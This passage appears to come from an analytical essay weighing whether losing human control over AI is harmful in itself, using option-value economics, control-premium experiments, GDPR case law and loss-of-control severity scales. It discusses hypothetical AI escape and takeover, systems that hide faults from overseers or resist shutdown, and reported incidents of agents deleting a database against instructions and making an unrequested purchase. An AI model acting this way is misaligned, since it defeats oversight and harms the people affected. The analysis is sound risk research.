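Case A could easily be a trespass of this kind, since an escaped agent has to run somewhere. If this one spent nine days on a stranger's servers, used only spare capacity and deleted its files afterwards, it did roughly what the napper did. The owner of the servers then has a complaint against the developer, if the developer was to blame, even if there was never any danger and nothing needs repair. The arguments about imposed risk couldn't explain that. But only the owner has this complaint, not the rest of the public.

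A critic of the in-itself view can describe case B the same way. The systems occupy the people's government as the stranger occupied the bed. The people are entitled to object that somebody has violated their rights, but they are no worse off.

One could reply, using Feinberg's definition of harm, that the stranger did harm you, because he set back your legitimate interest in deciding who sleeps in your bed. But then nearly every violation of a right is a harm, because people nearly always have an interest in others respecting their rights. The nap would harm you even if you never found out about it.

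A better reply is that a wrong requires a wrongdoer, and case B might not have one. Ripstein's account concerns how people treat one another. If a company installed the systems in a coup, someone has wronged the people. If the systems took over through the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, with everyone acting reasonably at each step, perhaps nobody has. But the people's position is the same in both cases, and if they have lost something in the gradual one, the loss can't consist in being wronged.

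It also matters that the nap ends. Suppose the stranger keeps a key and uses the house whenever the owner is out, for the rest of her life. He never damages anything, but she knows about him and can never change the locks. She seems worse off than her neighbours, because a house isn't fully hers if she can't keep a stranger out of it. Case A resembles the single nap, while case B resembles the stranger who keeps the key. Some of her trouble is no doubt unease, which is an effect, and people will disagree about whether any harm remains once she has got used to him.

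Consent helps to separate the two readings because it can cancel a wrong without cancelling a harm. A patient who agrees to an amputation has no complaint against the surgeon, but she has still lost her leg. If the people of B chose their situation freely, nobody wronged the voters. Someone who thinks self-determination only protects people against wrongs would have to say that nothing bad happened to them. A defender of the in-itself view can say that the voters agreed to a harm, perhaps for good reasons, and that their grandchildren bear it without having agreed.

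## The argument from option value

The grandchildren in case B will know far more about how the AI systems govern than the voters who installed them, but they won't be able to act on that knowledge. A voter who foresaw this might refuse a permanent handover but accept one that later generations could undo, even if she expected the systems to govern well and didn't value having a say for its own sake. She would be protecting what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

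### Forests and ring roads

Two papers introduced the idea in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher took up the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain outcomes as certain. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry looked at plans for a ring road around Paris that could destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

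Comparing averages leaves out the planner's ability to choose later. Suppose nobody yet knows whether a forest will turn out to be worth a lot or a little. A planner who decides today compares the road with the forest's average worth. If she waits until its worth is known, she can build the road only if the forest is worth little.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, lists three conditions for this advantage: the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and the planner can learn something by waiting. The usual rule is to clear a forest if farming the land has a higher expected value than preserving the forest for good. If the planner can wait, clearing it now must have a higher expected value than waiting and then making the better choice, which is a stricter test.

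Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the 1974 model. If a and b are the later results of two choices, then

option value = E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b])

where E stands for expected value. The first term is the expected result for someone who learns the truth and then chooses, and the second is the expected result for someone who has to choose now. Fisher shows that the difference is never negative, and that it doesn't depend on disliking risk. It is zero if nobody learns anything by waiting. Economists have also used "option value" for an older concept that does depend on attitudes to risk and can be negative, which is why the OECD calls this one "quasi-option value".

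### A handover with a way back

Suppose a city is deciding whether to let an AI system run its water supply. With probability 0.8 the system works well and the city gains 100, in millions of dollars. With probability 0.2 it fails and the city loses 300. Without the system, the city neither gains nor loses. If the handover is final, its expected value is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

Now suppose the city can take back the water supply for nothing, once it knows whether the system works and before any damage occurs. It will keep a good system and drop a bad one, so the expected value is

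0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

The power to take the water supply back is therefore worth 60. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Final handover | Revocable handover | Worth of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure has probability 0.2 and the city always catches it in time | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| The city catches only half of the failures in time | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Failure has probability 0.02 and the city always catches it | 92 | 98 | 6 |
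| Taking the supply back from a failing system costs 250 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| The city also drops 30 per cent of good systems by mistake | 20 | 56 | 36 |

In the first row, the 60 is the expected damage that the city avoids by keeping control (0.2 × 300). Option value in the economists' sense measures expected consequences, and the OECD chapter says that the decision rule still rests on expected values. It also quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who say that analysts can't estimate quasi-option value separately and add it to a cost-benefit sum, because it is the benefit of making decisions in a better way. Likewise, a severity scale that already includes 60 of expected damage from an uncontrolled system would count the same failures twice if it added 60 for the lost option.

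The third row is the most difficult for anyone who hopes option value will support the in-itself view. The power to revoke a system is worth less as people become more confident in the system, and it would be worth nothing if they were certain. If the city could save 10 by removing the manual controls, then on these figures it should keep them if the probability of failure is 0.2 and remove them if it is 0.02.

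But the engineers should allow for being wrong about the probability. Suppose they estimate it at 0.02 but think there is a one-in-ten chance that their tests were worthless, in which case the right figure would be 0.2. The overall probability of failure is then 0.038 and the option is worth 11.4, so they should keep the controls after all.

The last row shows a limit to Fisher's result that option value is never negative. The result assumes that people choose well once they learn the truth. A city that panicked and dropped more than three-quarters of its good systems would do better without the power to drop them.

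The option's value also depends on who would bear the loss. If the developer would lose 50 from a failure and the public 250, the option is worth 10 to the developer and 50 to the public. A developer that considers only its own losses will give up the option for too little in return.

There isn't much evidence on how large option value is in practice. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues estimated it for tropical forests in Costa Rica and found that it justified keeping more forest, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation people implicitly wanted for deciding at once, instead of a year later when they would know more, was over 75 per cent of their average willingness to pay.

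### When the way back closes slowly

The city could lose most of the option's value without any system escaping. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this could happen across an economy. AI systems start by writing emails and doing paperwork, then supervise departments, then run supply chains too large for any person to manage. Each step saves money, and firms that refuse fall behind. Eventually nobody can remove the systems from essential infrastructure and markets without risking a collapse. The fourth row of the table shows this on a small scale. The off switch still works, but using it costs 250, so the power to use it is worth only 10. At a cost of 300 or more, that power would be worth nothing.

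People can also become worse at noticing failures. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it "passive" loss of control when people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. People can still switch such a system off as easily as before, but they don't know when to do it. Something similar happened in case C, where the operators could have switched the system off at any time but lost $50 million because they didn't act soon enough.

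The report contrasts this with "active" loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it. The second row of the table is too optimistic for active loss of control, because the failures people miss are then likely to be the worst ones. A city that catches half of all faults in testing can't assume it would catch half of the systems that hide their faults.

A trial period may not help either. Charlier (1997), in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers decisions in which people must commit to an irreversible project to learn whether it is worthwhile. The usual case for caution can then disappear, and his example is the release of genetically modified organisms. The people of case B might be in a similar position. They could try the systems for ten years and keep the right to dismiss them, but if the systems govern well only while people can dismiss them,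 people will learn nothing from the trial about how the systems would govern afterwards. A defender of caution would say this is a reason not to commit at all, but on expected value the choice depends on how likely the possible outcomes are and how good or bad they would be.

Keeping a choice open has drawbacks too. The post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility comes in degrees, that waiting often reduces the benefits gradually, and that people who wait sometimes miss their chance altogether. The OECD makes a similar point about global warming. Governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they can't recover, but they allow warming they can't reverse. If the systems in case B would cut deaths from disease, a country that spent thirty years making sure of them would also suffer an irreversible loss, because people would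 die whom the systems could have saved.

### What is gone on the day control goes

Suppose the city agreed to a revocable handover, and its engineers later discover that the manual controls no longer work. The water is as clean as before and nobody has been hurt, but the expected value of the arrangement has fallen from 80 to 20. A buyer who knew the facts would now offer the city 60 less for the water company.

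Economists treat the loss of an option as a real cost at the moment the choice disappears. The OECD chapter quotes Dixit and Pindyck, who wrote the standard book on investment under uncertainty, as saying that an irreversible investment "kills" the option to wait, and that the lost option is an opportunity cost of the investment. The firm incurs this cost whatever happens to prices later.

So a defender of the consequence view can agree that something of value is lost on the day control is lost, but it is less clear that she has to call this a harm. Suppose a thief steals a lottery ticket the day before the draw, and the ticket turns out to be worthless. The owner lost something she could have sold that day. But if she would have kept it until the draw, the theft left her no poorer in the end. In Hanser's terms, she lost a good, but on the counterfactual account she wasn't harmed. The same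 is true of the city if its system turns out to be a good one, because it would never have used the manual controls.

Two features of option value make the present loss larger than a scale that counts only expected damage would suggest.

The economists' formula compares keeping the option with the best decision available without it, which may be to refuse the handover. A city that has already lost control can't refuse. Suppose the probability of failure were 0.4. A final handover would then be worth −60 and a revocable one 60. A sensible city would refuse the final handover, so the option would be worth 60. But if the city had accepted the revocable handover and then lost the manual controls, it would be left with an arrangement worth −60, a loss of 120.

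The other feature is that people can use control to replace something good with something better. Suppose a system is certain to bring in 100, but there is a 0.1 chance that someone later invents one that would bring in 300. The expected value is 120 for a city that can switch and 100 for a city that can't, so the lost option is worth 20 even though the system never does any damage. On the consequence view, then, there is an objection to case B even if the systems never govern badly, because people may come to want something the systems don't offer. The objection fails only if the systems will also adopt every improvement and adjust to every change in what people want.

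### Options nobody uses

Some philosophers and economists think that options matter even to people who will never use them. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of fasting. A person who fasts and a person who has no food may eat equally little, but only the first has chosen to. If having that choice is good for her, its value doesn't come from anything she eats.

The philosopher Michael Garnett explains Ian Carter's distinction between two ways liberty can be valuable. It has specific value as the freedom to do a particular thing, such as practising a religion or crossing the street, and non-specific value simply as liberty. Carter thinks liberals care about both, and that anyone who measures a person's freedom by adding up the worth of each thing she is free to do will miss the non-specific value.

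The non-specific value of having options may still depend on their consequences. Someone who doesn't know what she will want in twenty years has a reason to keep many options open, even if she can't say which are worth keeping. This is option value, and it shrinks as she learns more. The view that losing control is a harm in itself requires the stronger claim that having options is good even for someone who knows exactly what she will choose.

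One objection to the stronger claim is that people are sometimes better off with fewer options. Shops fit safes with time locks so that robbers gain nothing by threatening the clerk, and gamblers ask casinos to turn them away. The power to replace the systems in case B could be dangerous in the same way, because a would-be dictator could campaign to remove them and then rule in their place. A defender can reply that an option may be worth something and still be worth giving up, and that the shopkeeper can buy a different safe next year, whereas the people of B have given up the option they would need to recover the others.

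In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson makes a more systematic objection. He sets out five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, and argues that they lead to a paradox. One is that a set of options offers some freedom of this kind if rational people may differ about which option is best. Another concerns adding an option that every rational person must rank below the existing ones, and it is hard to see why such an addition should matter.

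The two conditions are useful for case B even if one sets the paradox aside. By Gustafsson's test, the power to replace the systems would not be worth having if every rational person would keep them. But rational people disagree about how much to tax, how much to spend on the old and when to go to war. Even very good systems have to settle such questions one way, so the people of B have lost a choice worth having by the same test.

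Counting options creates a different difficulty. Carter measures overall freedom by the range of actions and combinations of actions open to a person. The people of B have lost the power to replace their rulers, but they are richer and healthier, so they can travel, study and change jobs in ways they couldn't before. Their overall freedom may well have grown. Someone who thinks the one lost option outweighs these gains has to explain why it matters more than the others, and the explanation will depend on what that option allowed people to do. That is the argument from self-determination, and the non-specific value of freedom adds little to it.

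### Humanity's lost potential

Writers on existential risk apply a similar idea to the whole species. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it threatens to end intelligent life from Earth early, or to permanently destroy most of its potential for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He says this means getting locked into a bad set of futures, which could happen through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia.

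Case B doesn't destroy humanity's potential, because it involves only one country. If AI systems ran the whole world in the same way, the future would be locked in, but it wouldn't obviously be bad. Ord describes his dystopia as a world "with little or no value", which hardly fits a prosperous and healthy population.

The answer also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the systems lock in a future worth 100. If people had kept control, there might have been a 20 per cent chance of a magnificent future worth 1,000 and an 80 per cent chance of one worth 50. The expected value of keeping control would then have been 240, so humanity has lost more than half of it, though nobody alive would notice. If the best future had been worth only 200, with the same odds, the expected value would have been 80, and the handover was a gain.

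*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposes defining existential catastrophe this way, by expected value. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that the definition by lost potential is equivalent if "potential" is understood properly, though she says her argument isn't watertight. Lost potential, understood as she suggests, is a very large loss of expected value, so it belongs to the consequence view just as option value does. Greaves also discusses "existential eucatastrophe", Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. A permanent handover to good AI systems could be one if people left to themselves would probably have destroyed civilisation.

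Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to defining existential risk as the loss of large amounts of value. They say the definition depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share, and that using it is undemocratic for a field that claims to speak for humanity. This matters for a severity scale because, in the figures above, the worldwide version of B is a disaster or a success depending on how good a future nobody has seen would have been. An official who had to defend a grade in public could offer little support for either figure.

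*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids this by asking instead about people's agency, meaning their practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It is easier to check whether people have permanently lost this ability than to judge the worth of possible futures. By this test, the worldwide version of B is a catastrophe however well people live. But adopting the test assumes that losing this ability is terrible even when nothing better was available. That assumption is a form of the in-itself view and needs its own defence.

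### Nine days without a way to stop the agent

Case A differs from the forest and the ring road because the developer got control back. But any damage the agent did in the meantime might have been permanent, so the power to stop it was valuable on each of the nine days.

On the first day, the value of the power to stop the agent at once depended on how long the developer expected to be without it. On the earlier figures, the power was worth about $5.6 million to a developer that was sure of catching the agent the next morning, and $50 million to one that expected to need nine days. If the agent stayed loose for a year, the chance of disaster would be about a third, and the expected damage about $1.7 billion. The power was therefore worth about $210 million to a developer that thought the search was 90 per cent likely to take nine days and 10 per cent likely to take a year. Nearly four-fifths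 of that value came from the possibility of a year-long search.

Option value gives even someone who cares only about consequences a reason to ask early in an incident whether there is a clear path to regaining control. The *International AI Safety Report* includes this criterion in its definition of loss of control.

People who value options for their own sake can say that the developer lacked one for nine days. But the loss was small, because the company could still do almost everything else it did before, and the loss did not reduce humanity's potential.

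The developer gets the full value back only if the shutdown reached every copy of the agent. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a copy survives on a forgotten server and runs for a year before anyone finds it. If that copy is as dangerous as the original, the expected damage is still about $17 million when the developer declares the incident over.

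## How large the loss is: experiments, users and courts

Someone who thinks losing control is a harm in itself still has to say how large the harm is. She can calculate expected damage and option value from probabilities and losses, but the power to decide one's own affairs has no market price because nobody buys or sells it. Economists have tried to estimate its value by letting people in experiments pay to keep a decision. Judges have had to decide how much compensation to award people who lost control of their personal data and suffered no other harm.

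### Paying to decide

People who refuse to hand over a task often think they would do it better themselves. To measure the value of control apart from the result, an experimenter therefore has to know what result each person expects. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked participants for these expectations before offering them a choice. Their 2012 working paper of the same title describes the design in detail.

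Each participant had ten logic questions to answer, and an anonymous partner had ten different ones. The participant saw all twenty questions for fifteen seconds each and estimated the chance that the person assigned each one would get it right. She then made ten choices between two $20 bets, one that paid if she later answered a particular question correctly and one that paid if her partner correctly answered one of his. The screen showed her estimates beside the bets, so anyone who only wanted money would take the bet with the higher estimate.

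In the published results, participants bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent of the choices, but would have done so in 56.4 per cent if they had followed their own estimates. The average participant gave up 8 to 15 per cent of her expected earnings to keep control. The working paper, with 108 participants, has a smaller gap (59.9 against 56.3 per cent) but the same premium, which comes to between $0.62 and $1.19 on a bet worth about $8. The lower figure rests on the assumption that control was worth nothing to anyone who never knowingly took the worse bet.

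Few people would pay much to keep control. When the partner's chance was more than 20 percentage points better, almost everybody bet on the partner. The most common premium was zero, and a few people gave up money to depend on the partner. This is hard to reconcile with Krook's claim that no reward could compensate people for losing control, though he was writing about whole lives and these people were giving up control of a quiz question.

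Owens and colleagues think it is unclear whether someone who gives up a dollar for control is a dollar worse off. If she overrated her own chances, she lost the money by mistake, but if she knew the odds and wanted to rely on herself, she may have got what she wanted. Counting only the money would show a loss in both cases.

Some participants may have enjoyed winning by their own cleverness, which the people in case B can still do. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, removed skill from the experiment. Each participant chose repeatedly between two lotteries while a computer adjusted one of the prizes until she valued the two equally. She then accepted or refused a series of prices for picking one of them herself instead of leaving the pick to another person. Since she valued both lotteries equally, she couldn't get a better one by choosing.

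Among the 1,422 online participants, the average premium was 5 per cent of the lottery's expected value, and the median was below 1 per cent. About 54 per cent would pay to choose, 19 per cent wouldn't pay either way, and 27 per cent would pay to have somebody else choose. The average was 5.6 per cent among the half of participants whose choices were most consistent, so careless answers don't explain it.

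This is the closest laboratory parallel to the two versions of case B that have identical results and differ only in whether people could change their rulers. It supports the in-itself view insofar as most people put a positive value on deciding. But a defender who cites the average must also account for the 27 per cent. If control is good for people because they want it, the 27 per cent gain by losing it. If it is good for them whether or not they want it, as Nussbaum thinks, then what people will pay is poor evidence of its value, and the 5 per cent doesn't support her view.

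The premium people pay to keep control also depends on who or what would take over. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the other person with a coin toss, the average premium fell by half, although 47 per cent of participants would still pay something. People therefore seem to pay partly to avoid having another person decide for them, which fits the idea that only something with a will can dominate anyone.

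Estache (2025) describes a similar result from an experiment in which people solved tasks and chose whose answer would determine their pay. They preferred their own answer to a particular partner's, but not to a random draw between the two. People may care more about having some say than about deciding everything, although a half chance that your own answer counts is a weak form of control.

In some experiments the premium may include a liking for power over others. In Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, one participant could keep the right to decide on a project that also affected a second participant, or pass the right to him. The experimenters found the minimum terms on which she would pass it on. Later she valued the two resulting gambles with no decision attached. Most participants had given up the right only for a gamble they valued more than the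 one they would have had by keeping it. If control over other people isn't good in itself, anyone using such a figure to measure the loss in case B should leave out the part that reflects a liking for power.

### When the delegate is an AI system

People seem to mind delegating to an AI less than delegating to a human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran two laboratory experiments, on hiring and on forecasting, in which participants could delegate decisions to an AI or a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that people's reluctance to use algorithms may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to decide for themselves.

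If so, experiments with human delegates may overstate how much people value the control they lose to machines. Participants may also have minded losing control to a program less because a laboratory program obviously has no plans for the decision. People might feel differently about systems like those in case B, which govern a country.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let participants in a market game hand their pricing to a self-learning algorithm. Between 45 and 86 per cent did so, and significantly more delegated when they could override it. This result fits the consequence view just as well, because someone who cared only about money would also want the override to correct a bad price.

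*Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments in which 841 people compared algorithms with human decision-makers in matters of money and romance. The options varied in how much say they left people and how much benefit they offered. Participants cared about both, but the balance depended on the topic, so there may be no single value that people place on control.

Surveys have the same problem as the pricing game. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which covers tasks at work and in everyday life, people often wrote that an AI agent could do much of a task while they stayed involved, monitored it or made the final decision. They may want control for its own sake, or they may expect the agent to make mistakes. To separate these reasons, a survey would have to promise people a good result and convince them it would happen. Imagining a case B that never goes wrong is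 difficult for the same reason.

The results of these experiments are also hard to apply to a whole country. A participant who picks her own lottery has complete control over the pick, while one voter among 30 million has almost none over the government. Multiplying the premium for control over a lottery by the stakes of government would give a large number that measured the value of neither kind of control. Adding up the prices of single decisions doesn't work either, because someone who sells one decision can still choose whether to sell the next, and the people of case B have lost that choice as well.

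### What users approve of

Outside the laboratory, people hand decisions to chatbots without being paid to. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude on its consumer site between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers had Claude models rate the conversations to avoid reading users' messages themselves. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the models' ratings came within one severity level of a human's.

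The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, make her moral judgements for her, or take over decisions that depend on her values. They rated this potential separately from signs that any of these effects had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting that she had followed the assistant's advice. This resembles the distinction between a hazard and a loss.

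| What the conversation might distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The user's picture of reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| The user's value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| The user's actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality. The rates also vary a lot by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

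Some users asked the assistant for word-for-word messages to partners and relatives, sent them, and came back to complain that "it wasn't me". Others adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed, and some of them ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of the users who adopted these theories kept believing them.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, for all three kinds of distortion. The share of such conversations in this set also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but one reason may be that different people were leaving ratings.

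A thumbs-up shows that a person liked an answer when she got it. It is weak evidence that she lost nothing, because the answer may have damaged the judgement she uses to rate it. Someone who has come to believe that her colleagues are spying on her is likely to approve of a reply that agrees with her.

Regret is better evidence, because a user who regrets sending a message gives good reason to think that something went wrong. But a user who never complains may be content, may not have noticed a problem, or may have noticed and not told the chatbot. The researchers therefore treat their figures for distortions that actually happened as a probable lower bound.

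Users' approval still counts for something. The researchers allow that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", which would fit the 27 per cent who paid to avoid choosing. A critic who dismisses every satisfied user as deceived makes her claim impossible to test. A fairer test would be to tell users what had happened in their conversations, give them an easy way to reverse the decisions, and ask them again some months later. If they still approved, it would be hard to maintain that they had been harmed, at least on the view that what is good for people depends on what they want. Nobody can run this test fully in case B, because the decisions there are irreversible.

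The definition of disempowerment in *Who's in Charge?* also makes it hard to use these rates to measure how much control matters in itself. It depends on what people end up believing, valuing and doing, whether or not they could have decided otherwise. A doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions has the potential to disempower him, but he isn't disempowered if she acts in what he considers his best interest. By this standard, the people in case B may have lost nothing if they understand their situation and the systems act on their values. The study measures how often chatbots might mislead people or act against their values, which someone who holds the consequence view can also worry about.

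### What courts award for lost control of data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, even if the damage isn't financial. Its preamble lists loss of control over personal data as an example of damage, alongside identity theft and discrimination. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that compensation requires some damage as well as a breach, though the damage needn't be serious.

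In October 2024 the same court ruled in case C-200/23. Bulgaria's Registration Agency had published a company's founding document online, with a partner's address, signature and identity card details, and hadn't removed them when she asked. The judges held that losing control of one's data for a limited time, because an authority published it, may be enough to cause non-material damage. The person has to show that she actually suffered such damage, however slight, but doesn't have to show any further tangible consequences.

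This could mean that the loss of control is itself the damage, or that it causes damage, such as worry, which the person then has to prove. The second reading is close to Gomez's view that losing control is a psychological harm.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted the first reading a month later, in case VI ZR 10/24. The claimant was one of about 533 million Facebook users whose data appeared online in 2021. Strangers had entered huge quantities of phone numbers into Facebook's friend-finding tool, which let them match the numbers to names. He asked for at least €1,000. A court in Bonn awarded him €250, but an appeal court in Cologne rejected his claim entirely.

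The federal judges held that a brief loss of control over personal data can itself be damage, even if nobody misuses the data and the person cannot prove fear or worry. They sent the case back to Cologne and said they saw no legal objection to awarding around €100 for the loss of control alone. Someone who also proved psychological effects could receive more.

The judges also explained how to set the sum. A court should consider how sensitive the data are, how many people could have obtained them, how long the loss lasted, and whether the person can regain control. If she can do so with reasonable effort, the court can use that effort as a guide. In this case, that would mainly mean changing a phone number. The judges therefore treated the loss as a harm in itself, but let courts base the sum on the effort needed to undo it.

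If all 533 million people received a hundred euros each, the total would be about €53 billion, around a thousand times the damage in case C. Small losses to enough people can therefore outweigh almost any ordinary accident, even if nobody ever uses the data.

The UK Supreme Court gave a different answer in *Lloyd v Google* in 2021, under the older Data Protection Act 1998. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, alleging that Google had secretly tracked them in 2011 and 2012. To sue for everyone at once, he had to claim the same sum for each person without proving what had happened to any of them. He proposed £750 each, about £3 billion in all. He argued that everyone had lost control over their data and that this was damage in itself.

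Lord Leggatt, with whom the other judges agreed, held that the Act offered compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach, not for the breach itself. He also held that the court couldn't award damages without knowing how far Google had tracked each person. A user would get nothing if the court knew only that Google had unlawfully placed a tracking file on her phone.

The ruling gives the consequence view only limited support, because it depended on the wording of one Act. English judges had already awarded damages for loss of control over private information in the phone-hacking cases against the Mirror newspapers, and Lord Leggatt accepted that judges could award them in claims of that kind. Lloyd hadn't brought such a claim, which would have required evidence about each person.

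### How far an AI system is like personal data

Copies of an escaped agent, like copies of a leaked file, can survive in places that nobody has checked, so the owner may not know whether she has regained control. The German judges' questions also apply quite well to an escaped agent. An official grading case A would want to know how long the agent was loose, how far it could reach and whether the developer had got it back.

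But the people who lose control are different. Each Facebook user had a legal right over her own phone number, and the leak took away her power to decide who saw it. In case A the developer lost control of its agent. Members of the public had no right to direct the agent before it escaped, so the rulings give them no claim. If the agent had copied the records of 100,000 patients, those patients would have claims. At €100 each, the claims would total €10 million even if nobody had read the records, and health data might well justify more.

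An agent can also act, whereas a file does nothing until somebody uses it. Much of what makes an escaped agent frightening is therefore already included in the expected damage, and adding a separate sum for lost control would risk counting it twice. The same risk exists with data, since people mind a leak partly because someone may use the leaked number for fraud. The German judges avoided some of this double counting by basing the sum on the cost of regaining control instead of the danger of misuse.

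The awards also depend on somebody having broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company that proves it wasn't responsible for the event in any way pays nothing, although its users may have lost as much control as the victims of a careless company. Anyone using the €100 figure in a severity scale would have to decide whether to apply it to escapes that are nobody's fault. If losing control is a harm in itself, the figure should apply to them too, because the loss is the same.

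The €100 figure is a poor guide to case B, even though the case looks closer to the data cases because its people did have a right to take part in their own government. At €100 each, 30 million voters would receive €3 billion for the permanent loss of self-government, which is absurdly little for a whole country. The sum is so low because the judges had in mind a loss that a person could largely repair by changing her phone number. In case A, the cost of repair would be the cost of finding the agent and shutting it down, which the developer's accounts already include. Case B has no such figure, because nobody can regain control at any price.

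## Building a severity scale under each view

Anyone writing a severity scale still has to give case B a grade or explain why it has none. Case A is also awkward to grade, because the agent did no damage. Existing scales mostly grade either damage or warning signs. A new scale could follow one of five main designs, each of which either grades one of the four cases oddly or leaves part of the ranking to the reader.

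### Grading by dollars

To build their dollar scale, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios, meaning stories or detailed arguments about how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these described the outcome concretely enough to put a dollar cost on it, and Stix and colleagues had to estimate half of those costs themselves. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include engineered pandemics, a large war and the disruption of critical infrastructure.

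They plot each scenario by severity, which is how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They convert the cost into a score with this formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Each score is the logarithm of a scenario's cost as a percentage of the logarithm of $550 trillion, the cost plotted for human extinction. Extinction therefore scores 100, each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points, and each doubling adds about 2. This is a sensible way to fit scenarios costing between $30 billion and $550 trillion on one graph, but it can mislead. Case C, which costs $50 million, scores 52 (about 7.70 divided by 14.74). A reader who doesn't know the formula might think C was half as bad as extinction, when its cost is 11 million times smaller.

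Case D also scores 52. Case A cost nothing, and zero has no logarithm, but Stix and colleagues start the scale at $1, so the natural score for A is 0. If we use A's expected damage at the moment of escape, $50 million, A also scores 52.

Case B can't be plotted on the graph. Stix and colleagues count only bad outcomes as loss-of-control scenarios, and they leave out disempowerment because it is too uncertain. The formula couldn't score B anyway, because its people have gained money and a gain can't be entered as a cost. Yet Stix and colleagues describe the upper end of their scale as the point where humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense", and a worldwide version of B would fit that description without any financial loss.

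They use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario has the same score on both. They acknowledge that the two aren't always equivalent but think they are close enough for these 12 scenarios. In case A, severity and persistence are far apart. If one measured persistence by how long it took to regain control, A would have no severity but considerable persistence, and none of the three degrees of loss of control would fit it. The lowest, "deviation", is for events that are easy to contain, and the middle one is for events that do great damage.

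Stix and colleagues separate deviations from real losses of control at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion cost at which a 2011 American government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Case D falls well short, so they would call it a deviation. They say the same of two real incidents. In one, an AI coding system deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to change anything. In the other, an OpenAI agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

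Stix and colleagues draw the line there because all 12 scenarios cost more, so people who write about loss of control apparently don't mean smaller events. But people rarely write scenarios about escapes that come to nothing, and a scenario that described only a loss of influence would have failed the concreteness test. Their inference may be right about how people use the phrase, but it is not evidence that smaller losses of control are harmless. They accept that some contained incidents may be early signs of worse ones, which is a good reason to record them even on the consequence view.

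They also suggest other measures, such as rating how badly each person's health or well-being has suffered. A well-being measure could at least place B on the scale, but would rate it as an improvement unless having a say counted as part of well-being.

### Grading by warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a scale based mainly on what AI systems have started to do. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They list seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and taking resources without permission, and set five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

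| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators anywhere |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
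| 5, emergency | Control has fundamentally failed, corrections don't work and harm is happening at scale; or a system has successfully pursued misaligned goals with cascading effects |

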